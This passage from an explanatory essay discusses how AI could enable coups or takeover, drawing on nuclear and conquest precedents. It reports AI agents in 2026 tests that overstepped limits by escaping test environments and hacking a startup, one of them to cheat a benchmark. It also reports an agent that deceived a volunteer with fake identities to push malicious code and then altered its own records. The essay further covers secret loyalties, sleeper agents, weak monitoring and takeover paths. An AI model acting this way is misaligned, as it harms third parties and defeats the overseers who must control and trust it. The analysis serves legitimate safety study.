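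The monopoly may still have made Stalin more cautious, since according to Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, having his own bomb emboldened him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. But Communists had also just won the Chinese civil war, which gave him another reason for confidence. It is also unclear whether the American bomb kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, since American analysts at the time thought Stalin wanted to avoid a major war anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

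### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American leaders badly wanted to know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. They had one likely rival to watch and already knew how to build the weapon, so the forecast should have been easier than most. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, shows how widely the predictions varied. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official estimates.

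| When | Who | Predicted first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | perhaps 1947 |
| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | about 1951 |
| October 1946 | Intelligence analysts | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | Intelligence analysts | probably not before 1953 |
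| July 1948 | Intelligence analysts | most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| August 1949 | Intelligence analysts | most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The analysts issued the last of these estimates five days before the Soviet test. They repeated the estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced that it had happened. In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) had given mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible". The test came about ten months before the start of the official range and almost four years before the most likely date.

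One of the earliest forecasts of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last was also the most accurate. In September 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb almost exactly four years after the first American test. Later analysts made less accurate forecasts, even though they knew more about the Soviet programme.

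### What the analysts knew

The analysts had a good deal of evidence by the summer of 1949. A State Department memo attached to that July's estimate describes definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need. It also reports signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. But the analysts thought that they might be misreading those signs, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

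The memo reported that there was not even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite in the Soviet Union. It described a graphite reactor as possible, but estimated that heavy-water reactors alone could not produce enough plutonium before mid-1951. In fact, the Soviets had been making plutonium in a graphite reactor since 1948.

The most striking clue came in early 1947, when an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of it. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have that much uranium, because prewar geological surveys had found so little.

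Steury blames the error largely on this trust in the surveys. Groves had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium for the United States and its allies, and the analysts believed the shortage would hold the Soviets back. The shortage did slow them, but they found usable deposits of low-grade ore at home and took more uranium from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that uranium captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

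The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one that first ran in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts treated January 1950, 31 months after June 1947, as the earliest conceivable date for a Soviet bomb.

The American timetable would have given an excellent forecast with the right starting point. The first Soviet reactor began running on 25 December 1946, and counting the American timetable from that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. Steury nevertheless thinks American experience was a poor guide, because it left out the help the Soviets got from spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The match is partly luck, since the benefits of spying and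 the shortage of uranium may have roughly cancelled out. Still, the analysts could have improved their forecast a great deal by treating the American pace as the most likely one for the Soviets, not the fastest possible.

### Secrecy and vague predictions

People with more access to secrets often made worse predictions. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and knew about the uranium monopoly, so he expected the Soviets to need a very long time to build a bomb. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war thought them capable and gave shorter estimates. Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles but did not consider how much Stalin could force a poor country to sacrifice to overcome them.

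Groves also knew that Soviet spies had penetrated his project, but he seems not to have taken this into account. Burr estimates that the spies saved the Soviets a year or two. A later RAND report, which Time quoted, suggested that the real surprise was how long the Soviets had taken to build a bomb.

Many forecasts were also too vague to check. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. People repeated it in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept moving later. After the Soviet test, the CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, but he counted from the earliest date in the estimate and ignored the most likely one.

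Forecasts of advanced AI have similar weaknesses. Gordin notes that companies now keep the secrets, and that nobody agrees on what would count as artificial general intelligence. Some remedies are fairly simple. Forecasters can say exactly which event they are predicting, record the date, and ask what evidence, like the Bitterfeld calcium, they would expect to see if a rival were ahead of schedule.

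After 1949 many forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Robichaud explains that most governments decided the bomb was not worth building, especially when an ally offered protection or a rival threatened sanctions. The later forecasters overestimated how many governments would be as determined as the Soviet Union, whose determination the early forecasters had underestimated.

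### Whether AI would be easier to copy

The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still didn't test a bomb until four years after the United States did. Most of the work was producing uranium and plutonium, which the Soviets had to do even with stolen documents. A stolen AI model needs only chips to run on, so a monopoly on a particular model might be much shorter than the nuclear one.

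A monopoly on advanced chips could last longer than one on uranium. Uranium is fairly common in low-grade ore, so the attempt to control the supply was bound to fail eventually, while only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. But a rival may not need the best materials. Stalin's engineers managed with poor ore, and a determined government might manage with worse chips by using more electricity and better algorithms.

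Catching up also means something different with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to retaliate after an attack, extra American bombs added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would likewise add little. A country that reached the leader's old level a year later might still be unable to resist the leader, unless it could also protect its nuclear deterrent.

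### What an AI leader would have to build

If an AI leader's advantage depended on mass-producing new weapons, it would face the same problem the United States had in 1947. A leader that relied on hacking or persuasion would need far less production. This would be closer to the approach of Cortés and Pizarro, who gained much of their power by taking over the armies and governments they found.

The conquerors were also far more willing to take risks than Truman was. Cortés invaded Mexico against orders, destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat, and defeated a Spanish force that came to arrest him. He could expect great wealth if he won and prison if he gave up. An elected president with a moderate lead would have much more to lose. The leader of a coup, or an AI system that expected its makers to shut it down, might weigh risks more like Cortés did.

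### Choosing between the precedents

The two cases also differ in how well the weaker side understood the danger. Atahualpa let Pizarro approach because he did not know what the Spaniards had done in Mexico. Stalin knew about the American bomb before Hiroshima and immediately set out to match it. Japan faced far stronger Western powers in the 1850s, but it had time to learn about them and modernise its army, and it stayed independent.

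Today's leading AI powers watch each other closely and are only months apart, so a contest between them looks more like the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 than the Spanish invasion of the Aztec Empire in 1519. Countries with no advanced AI, no nuclear weapons and no strong allies may be closer to the Aztecs' position. The Spanish invasion would also be a better comparison for the great powers if one developer secretly pulled far ahead, or if AI systems could win human allies in ways that nobody had learned to recognise. Britain's industrial lead is a third possible precedent. Britain grew powerful over generations, while its main rivals learned from it and caught up.

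These precedents are not enough to estimate how likely AI is to produce total control. Kokotajlo says that his cases prove nothing about AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe treat the nuclear episode as roughly one observation, which a single large shock could have changed. The conquests do show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than all its opponents combined, and the American monopoly shows that whoever first gets a revolutionary weapon does not always dominate everyone else.

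## How AI could free a ruler from depending on other people

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay a decision or leak it, and workers can strike. According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police limit a government in two ways. They can disobey a particular order, and if the government does enough harm to the people they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. A lead in AI would not remove these limits by itself. Whoever held that lead would also have to replace the people who might refuse.

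Governments also have fewer skilled people than they would like. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites an intelligence linguist who can interpret all 22 dialects of Arabic. Such people are so rare that an agency has to choose whom to listen in on. If AI did their work, the agency could listen in on far more people, including the country's own citizens.

### How coups succeed

In a military coup, part of the army seizes the government illegally, by force or the threat of it. According to Forethought, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes with only a few battalions. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* how so few troops can be enough. Tom Davidson summarises the book in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

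According to Singh, soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to be on the winning side. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do. Before a coup, everyone expects the army to defend the government, so even officers who hate the government obey it. To change that expectation, the plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy important buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable. Some plotters invite the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

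A simplified calculation shows how this can win over officers who prefer the government. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at s and supporting the government at v, and thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding. Backing the coup is then worth s × p, and backing the government is worth s × (1 − p) + v. The officer joins the coup if

p > ½ × (1 + v/s)

If v is a fifth of s, the officer switches sides once the coup looks more than 60% likely to succeed. If v is at least as large as s, no radio announcement will persuade the officer to switch.

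Soldiers in established democracies are mostly in that last position. They are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so probably nobody would follow a general who declared a coup. Davidson considers these countries much less secure against an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his power. The leader might fill the courts and legislature with supporters and change the law to strengthen his office. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

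Plotters also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. It could not run the country without people who no longer wanted to work with it.

### AI that openly obeys one person

Forethought's report identifies three ways in which AI could make coups easier. The first is singular loyalty, in which AI systems loyal to one person would replace soldiers or officials who could refuse orders. This would require AI that could do their jobs, an institution that used it widely, and a chain of command that gave one person's orders priority. Heads of state and senior officers could arrange this most easily because they already have the authority to give orders.

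A government could create this danger without planning a coup. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If an army removed the operators without giving that responsibility to anyone else, nothing would prevent the AI from carrying out an illegal order. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current American law to program military robots to obey the president.

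Loyal AI could also help a ruler who had no robots. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave supporters alone. Replacing an electoral commission's staff with loyal AI would be especially dangerous, since their job is to stop the government from cheating. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work. A government that earned most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

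But a ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would need the companies that supplied and maintained it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of their AI systems, makes this point in discussing older research on dictators, who need armies but also fear them. It describes AI as giving the state more capacity but making its leader dependent on AI agents and their providers. The leader could escape this dependence only by also controlling the providers or by owning machines that could maintain themselves.

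### AI with a hidden loyalty

The second is secret loyalty. This could threaten a government only if an institution such as the army relied on the AI and everyone who tested it missed its hidden allegiance. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are most likely to create such an AI, especially if AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. Government officials and foreign spies could also do it.

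Secret loyalty removes a different check. Courts, legislators and journalists can oppose a plan to make an army obey one person before it is carried out, but only if they know about it. Plotters have usually had to recruit people one at a time, and each recruit might talk. Copies of one AI model can fill thousands of jobs, so a single compromised model could affect a whole workforce.

In experiments, researchers have deliberately built "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally until a certain condition is met and then pursue another goal. These experiments make secret loyalty technically plausible, but they don't show whether it could survive years of use and inspection by people looking for it. Detection would be hardest if one company were far ahead of everyone else, because outside inspectors would understand its models much less well than the company did.

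### Capabilities that only a few people have

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Their organisation would need to have weak internal controls, and either be far ahead of its competitors or withhold its best model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system and gradually start using it for their own purposes. A president could have the same kind of access if the government ran the leading project.

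If only the ruler had access to advanced AI, opponents would be less able to see what was happening and organise against it. In an executive coup, both sides look for allies, legal arguments and public support. A president who alone had superhuman advice might win most of these contests while staying formally within the law. The president could also find it easier to put loyal AI systems in place elsewhere, since AI could advise on the politics of getting an army to accept them.

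Forethought describes a scenario that closely fits Singh's theory. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters who control it make it tell them all that the army already supports the coup. This would serve the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, but each officer would receive the message privately from a source they trusted. An army could reduce this risk by keeping some ways for officers to communicate without AI.

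### How many AI workers a company could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation is

human-equivalent workers = (total computing power ÷ computing power per copy) × (8,760 ÷ 1,800)

The last term is included because a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Nobody knows how much computation the brain does, so Forethought uses a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. This uncertainty accounts for all of the ten-thousandfold spread in the result. Both ends of the range imply that the project has about 10^23 operations per second in total, enough for a million to ten billion copies.

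An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the project would need the equivalent of 100 million of them. If its computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate Epoch AI reports for computing capacity, the project would need about 2.2 million at the end of 2026 to reach that number by the end of 2030. If its computing power tripled every year, about 1.2 million would be enough. The largest companies probably already operate at roughly this scale, so the estimate of total computing power still looks reasonable. But the project would have to use every chip at full speed to run AI workers, leaving none to train new models or serve customers.

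The assumption about ability is more doubtful. Forethought describes AI that surpasses top human experts, but the models Epoch AI tested in November 2026 all fell short of its standard for employees. Millions of copies of those models would still need a lot of supervision. However, the length of the tasks AI can do has grown very quickly since the estimate, and four years remain.

Forethought says that such a project could put far more labour into weapons research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now. At the low end of the range, 5 million AI workers would equal only a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide, but they would still outnumber the people employed in any one of those fields. AI workers in a data centre would need robots to do physical jobs such as guarding a building. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid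 robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots need much more technical progress before they can do everything people do.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to supply the American military on the military's terms. Its 2024 contract did not allow the Department of Defense to use its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

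Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could not exercise the judgement of professional troops. He also said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency production powers to force it to remove the limits. He called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

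The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, its rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only work done directly under the department's contracts.

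The government argued that a supplier's restrictions could endanger military operations. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of risking American lives through ideological posturing. In court, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect as it would hardware. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that operational decisions belong to the military.

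The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department's decision reasonable and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

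A company that refuses such a contract acts a little like an official who refuses an order, and the dispute suggests that this is a fairly weak check. Forethought had counted terms of service among the safeguards that a government could not remove on its own, yet the Pentagon could leave Anthropic's terms in place, punish the company and buy from someone else. The courts were a stronger check, at least on punishment, but Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that even after Judge Lin's ruling, the department remained free to change suppliers and planned to finish phasing out Claude by the end of September.

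The government also has a good argument. If a private company could decide what an elected government's army may do, its executives would have a great deal of power that voters never gave them. The department's language also would not have permitted a coup, because a coup is not a lawful use. But someone has to decide what is lawful when the order comes, and the word "lawful" is little protection if that person is also the one giving the order.

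### The restricted release of Mythos

In another case from 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit software weaknesses without human help. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group that uses the model for defence and includes Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

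Anthropic reasoned that defenders needed a head start because securing the world's software could take years, while AI might become much more capable within months. Forethought had recommended much the same policy, giving powerful hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems. By that reasoning, the restriction made a coup by hacking less likely.

However, it also meant that one company chose, by its own criteria, who could use the model and who could prepare for it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misused this position, but outsiders can't tell from exclusive access alone whether the reasons for it are good. Forethought wanted several independent groups to monitor how defenders use such tools, and it recommended against leaving any dangerous capability with a single actor. The company's discretion was also limited, since the American government could decide who had access, as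 it did when it ordered foreign nationals to be cut off.

As long as the leading companies stay within a few months of each other, a restriction like this gives nobody exclusive access for long. It would matter much more if automated research had put one company far ahead.

### Would the army be automated in time?

Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and generals have good reason to distrust weapons that might attack their own government. Forethought expects competition with rival powers to overcome this caution, particularly in a crisis. A coup also would not require a fully automated army. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that automating 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

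That figure is an illustration, and it depends on a condition that is hard to meet. Soldiers who see a human regiment join a coup learn that its officers expect to win, but they learn nothing about what other people think from robots obeying the commander they were built to obey. Human units might therefore be more willing to resist robots than to resist fellow soldiers, if they had weapons that worked against robots. The danger seems greatest when an army has automated so much that its remaining soldiers no longer have a realistic chance of resisting successfully.

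Buying from several suppliers would help if one company had secretly compromised its systems, because the other companies' systems could oppose them. But if five suppliers each provided a fifth of the force, any one of them would exceed Davidson's 10%, so the others' systems would have to resist actively. The suppliers might also use the same AI to design their products, which would give the products the same hidden flaws. And having several suppliers would offer little protection against a head of state who openly demands obedience from all of them and rewards whichever agrees first.

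Company leaders who tried to seize power would face a state with far more force than they have. The Pentagon dispute supports this objection, since Anthropic could only go to court. Forethought replies that a company would not need its own army if the state's army secretly answered to its chief executive. Alternatively, a company with automated factories might build weapons before the government understood what it was doing. Both replies depend on the company being so far ahead that the government cannot check or replace its products. The Pentagon had other suppliers and allowed 180 days to remove Claude. With only one adequate supplier, threats to drop it would have been much less credible.

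### AI that obeys the law

An AI system could also refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws, and that the law give these agents duties without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that have no legal personality. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that an agent will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving it any public power.

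This would restore the check that singular loyalty removes. An army of law-following machines might resist a coup better than human soldiers would, because the machines' choice of side would not depend on who was likely to win. In the calculation above, their v would be far larger than their s.

Requiring AI to follow the law would work less well when the law is unclear, which is common in a constitutional crisis. Forethought considers three ways for AI to settle such cases and finds a problem with each. AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give the writers too much power. It could defer to a court or committee, but then that body could stage a coup, since the AI would enforce even an absurd ruling. Or it could interpret the text on its own, but someone might find an unanticipated loophole. Forethought recommends testing the systems on a huge number of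 strange and controversial cases to find out which rules fail least often.

A ruler who had taken over the courts and legislature could also change the law, then give law-following machines orders that were legal. The proposal would therefore protect much better against a sudden military coup than against the gradual takeovers that have recently threatened democracies. Machines that overrule their commanders would also be dangerous if their judgement were bad.

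### Rules, audits and divided control

Forethought wants AI companies to forbid their models from helping with coups. It wants this rule in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave and that companies use in training it. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Forethought also wants AI to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems, even though doing so may be legal, and to refuse to help people get around a company's security.

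Such rules are hard to apply. Finding a weakness in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking it, and lobbying can be part of a power grab or of ordinary politics. A plan might become visible only across many conversations, so Forethought wants companies to keep records and review them later. Companies also sometimes make versions of their models without the usual restrictions, for example to test what the models can do. If an executive can use one of these versions alone, a rule in a public document offers no protection.

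For this reason, many of the proposals concern the people at the top of AI companies. Outside auditors would have access to the model's inner workings and training data so they could check it for hidden loyalties. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Security would have to protect against the chief executive as well as foreign spies. Companies would tell employees, legislators from all major parties and independent experts what their best systems could do, including those they used only internally.

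One safeguard would be for armies to divide control of autonomous weapons among many officers, or to require several people to approve a large operation. If each of three officials had an independent 10% chance of approving an illegal order, all three would approve it only once in a thousand cases. If the president had chosen all three for their loyalty, they might be almost certain to approve it. Forethought also suggests a separate off-switch under human control, and perhaps a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

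An ambitious leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that some people only try to seize power when an easy opportunity appears, so even imperfect safeguards would stop them. Powerful people might also support the safeguards because none of them can be sure of winning. This second argument is most convincing now, while several companies and politicians have a roughly equal chance. It would be much less convincing once one of them was clearly ahead.

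Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no commander can overthrow them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies the same idea to AI by asking whether any one group could block every way of recovering control. Suppose a government could stop rebellious drones by having their manufacturer switch them off, having a cloud provider cut off their computing power, or using a communications company to rally human troops. Plotters would have to win over all three companies to block these responses, but only one if a single firm did all three jobs. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging the leading AI developers into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, such as a reckless race or the theft of models by foreign spies.

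## How control could pass to AI systems themselves

Most safeguards against a coup aim to stop people from misusing AI. But control could also pass to AI systems themselves, leaving no human in charge. The systems could take power, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

Developers shape an AI model's aims indirectly, by rewarding the behaviour they want during training, and the model may learn different aims from the ones they intended. Such a model could be dangerous without hating anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that resources, freedom of action and continued operation are useful for many objectives, so a system might seek them even if its final aim had nothing to do with power. They add that whether it does so depends on the system and its constraints,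 and that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist shutdown.

An AI takeover would follow much the same steps as the coups that Davidson describes, with a few differences:

| Step | Coup using AI | Takeover by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI can do the work of soldiers, officials or hackers | The same |
| Aims | Someone makes the AI loyal to a small group | Training produces aims that nobody chose |
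| Detection | Inspectors miss the loyalty, or leaders overrule them | Inspectors miss the aims |
| Position | Plotters put the AI in important jobs | People put it there because it is useful |
| Seizure | The AI carries out the plotters' plan | The AI carries out its own |
| Result | A few people rule while the AI obeys them | No human rules |

Davidson points out that many safeguards against coups, such as audits of a model's aims, would also work against an AI takeover. The main difference is where the bad aims come from. A person plotting a coup has to act on the plan, so investigators can look for instructions, altered training data or a colleague who refused to help. Accidental misalignment leaves no such evidence, but the model's developers have good reason to help inspectors find the problem, whereas an executive who had planted a secret loyalty would obstruct them. Rules about who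 may give orders are less useful against a misaligned AI, since requiring three officials to approve an operation only helps if the AI waits for their approval.

A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would struggle to find people to supervise the AI and would have to trust it. If the AI then handed power to the leader, that would be some evidence that it was obedient. But a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place for years if foreign governments preferred to deal with a person.

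### How much is known about current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and rates the risk as low. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's previous report rated it "very low".

Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if the models were misaligned in this way. It bases the claim about unnoticed misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic thinks each kind of evidence alone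 makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely".

That reasoning is sound if the four kinds of evidence are independent. If each cut the odds of misalignment to a third, together they would cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But a model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere, which would weaken several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

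METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They were much more critical of the methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

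Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR gained wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, it could rise quickly. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. Better safeguards might make up for this, but somebody would have to show that they worked. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to seize control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators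 to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests. *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked a startup to cheat on a benchmark. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests.

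Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 records of model activity. The company did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

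The UK's AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case, in which it had deliberately given the agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the institute ran 122 tests on seven models, so the other six went beyond the limits in one of 79 runs.

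In the most serious run, the Mythos 5 agent created false identities and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Experts disagree about how worrying this is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The testers had turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking. Mitchell is more worried about people who give capable agents such tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour itself extremely seriously. Companies stand to gain billions by preventing it, yet models from several of them still do it.

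According to a critic whose complaints are listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that its incidents came from the faulty set-up and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then retreated from that claim. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

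The agents were trying to finish the tasks people had given them, and no public evidence shows them seeking power or pursuing any other larger aim of their own. An agent seeking power would probably try to keep its access after the task ended and gather resources useful for other purposes. The closest behavior in the British tests was that some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, which could easily have been a by-product of the task.

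But the incidents make some steps of a takeover more plausible. Agents crossed limits and deceived a stranger for a trivial goal, so they might do worse for a larger one. Detection was also poor. Anthropic took seven months to find one break-in, and the British institute had no system designed to monitor the tests in real time. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested.

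### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need people's work to function. If AI did that work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and would find it harder to steer deliberately.

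The economy is the clearest example. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced workers, more of the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its competitors and might go out of business. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make people easier to replace.

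People could become richer while this happened. Suppose the economy grew by 18% a year and people's total income by 5%. After 20 years, their income would be more than 2.5 times as high, but their share of the economy would have fallen by about 90%. They might then be unable to outbid AI-run businesses for land and energy, so even basic goods could become expensive.

Culture is harder to measure. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities adopting it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep spreading such an idea. They could also test huge numbers of messages to find ones people cannot resist, before society learns to recognise the danger.

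Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' AI. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

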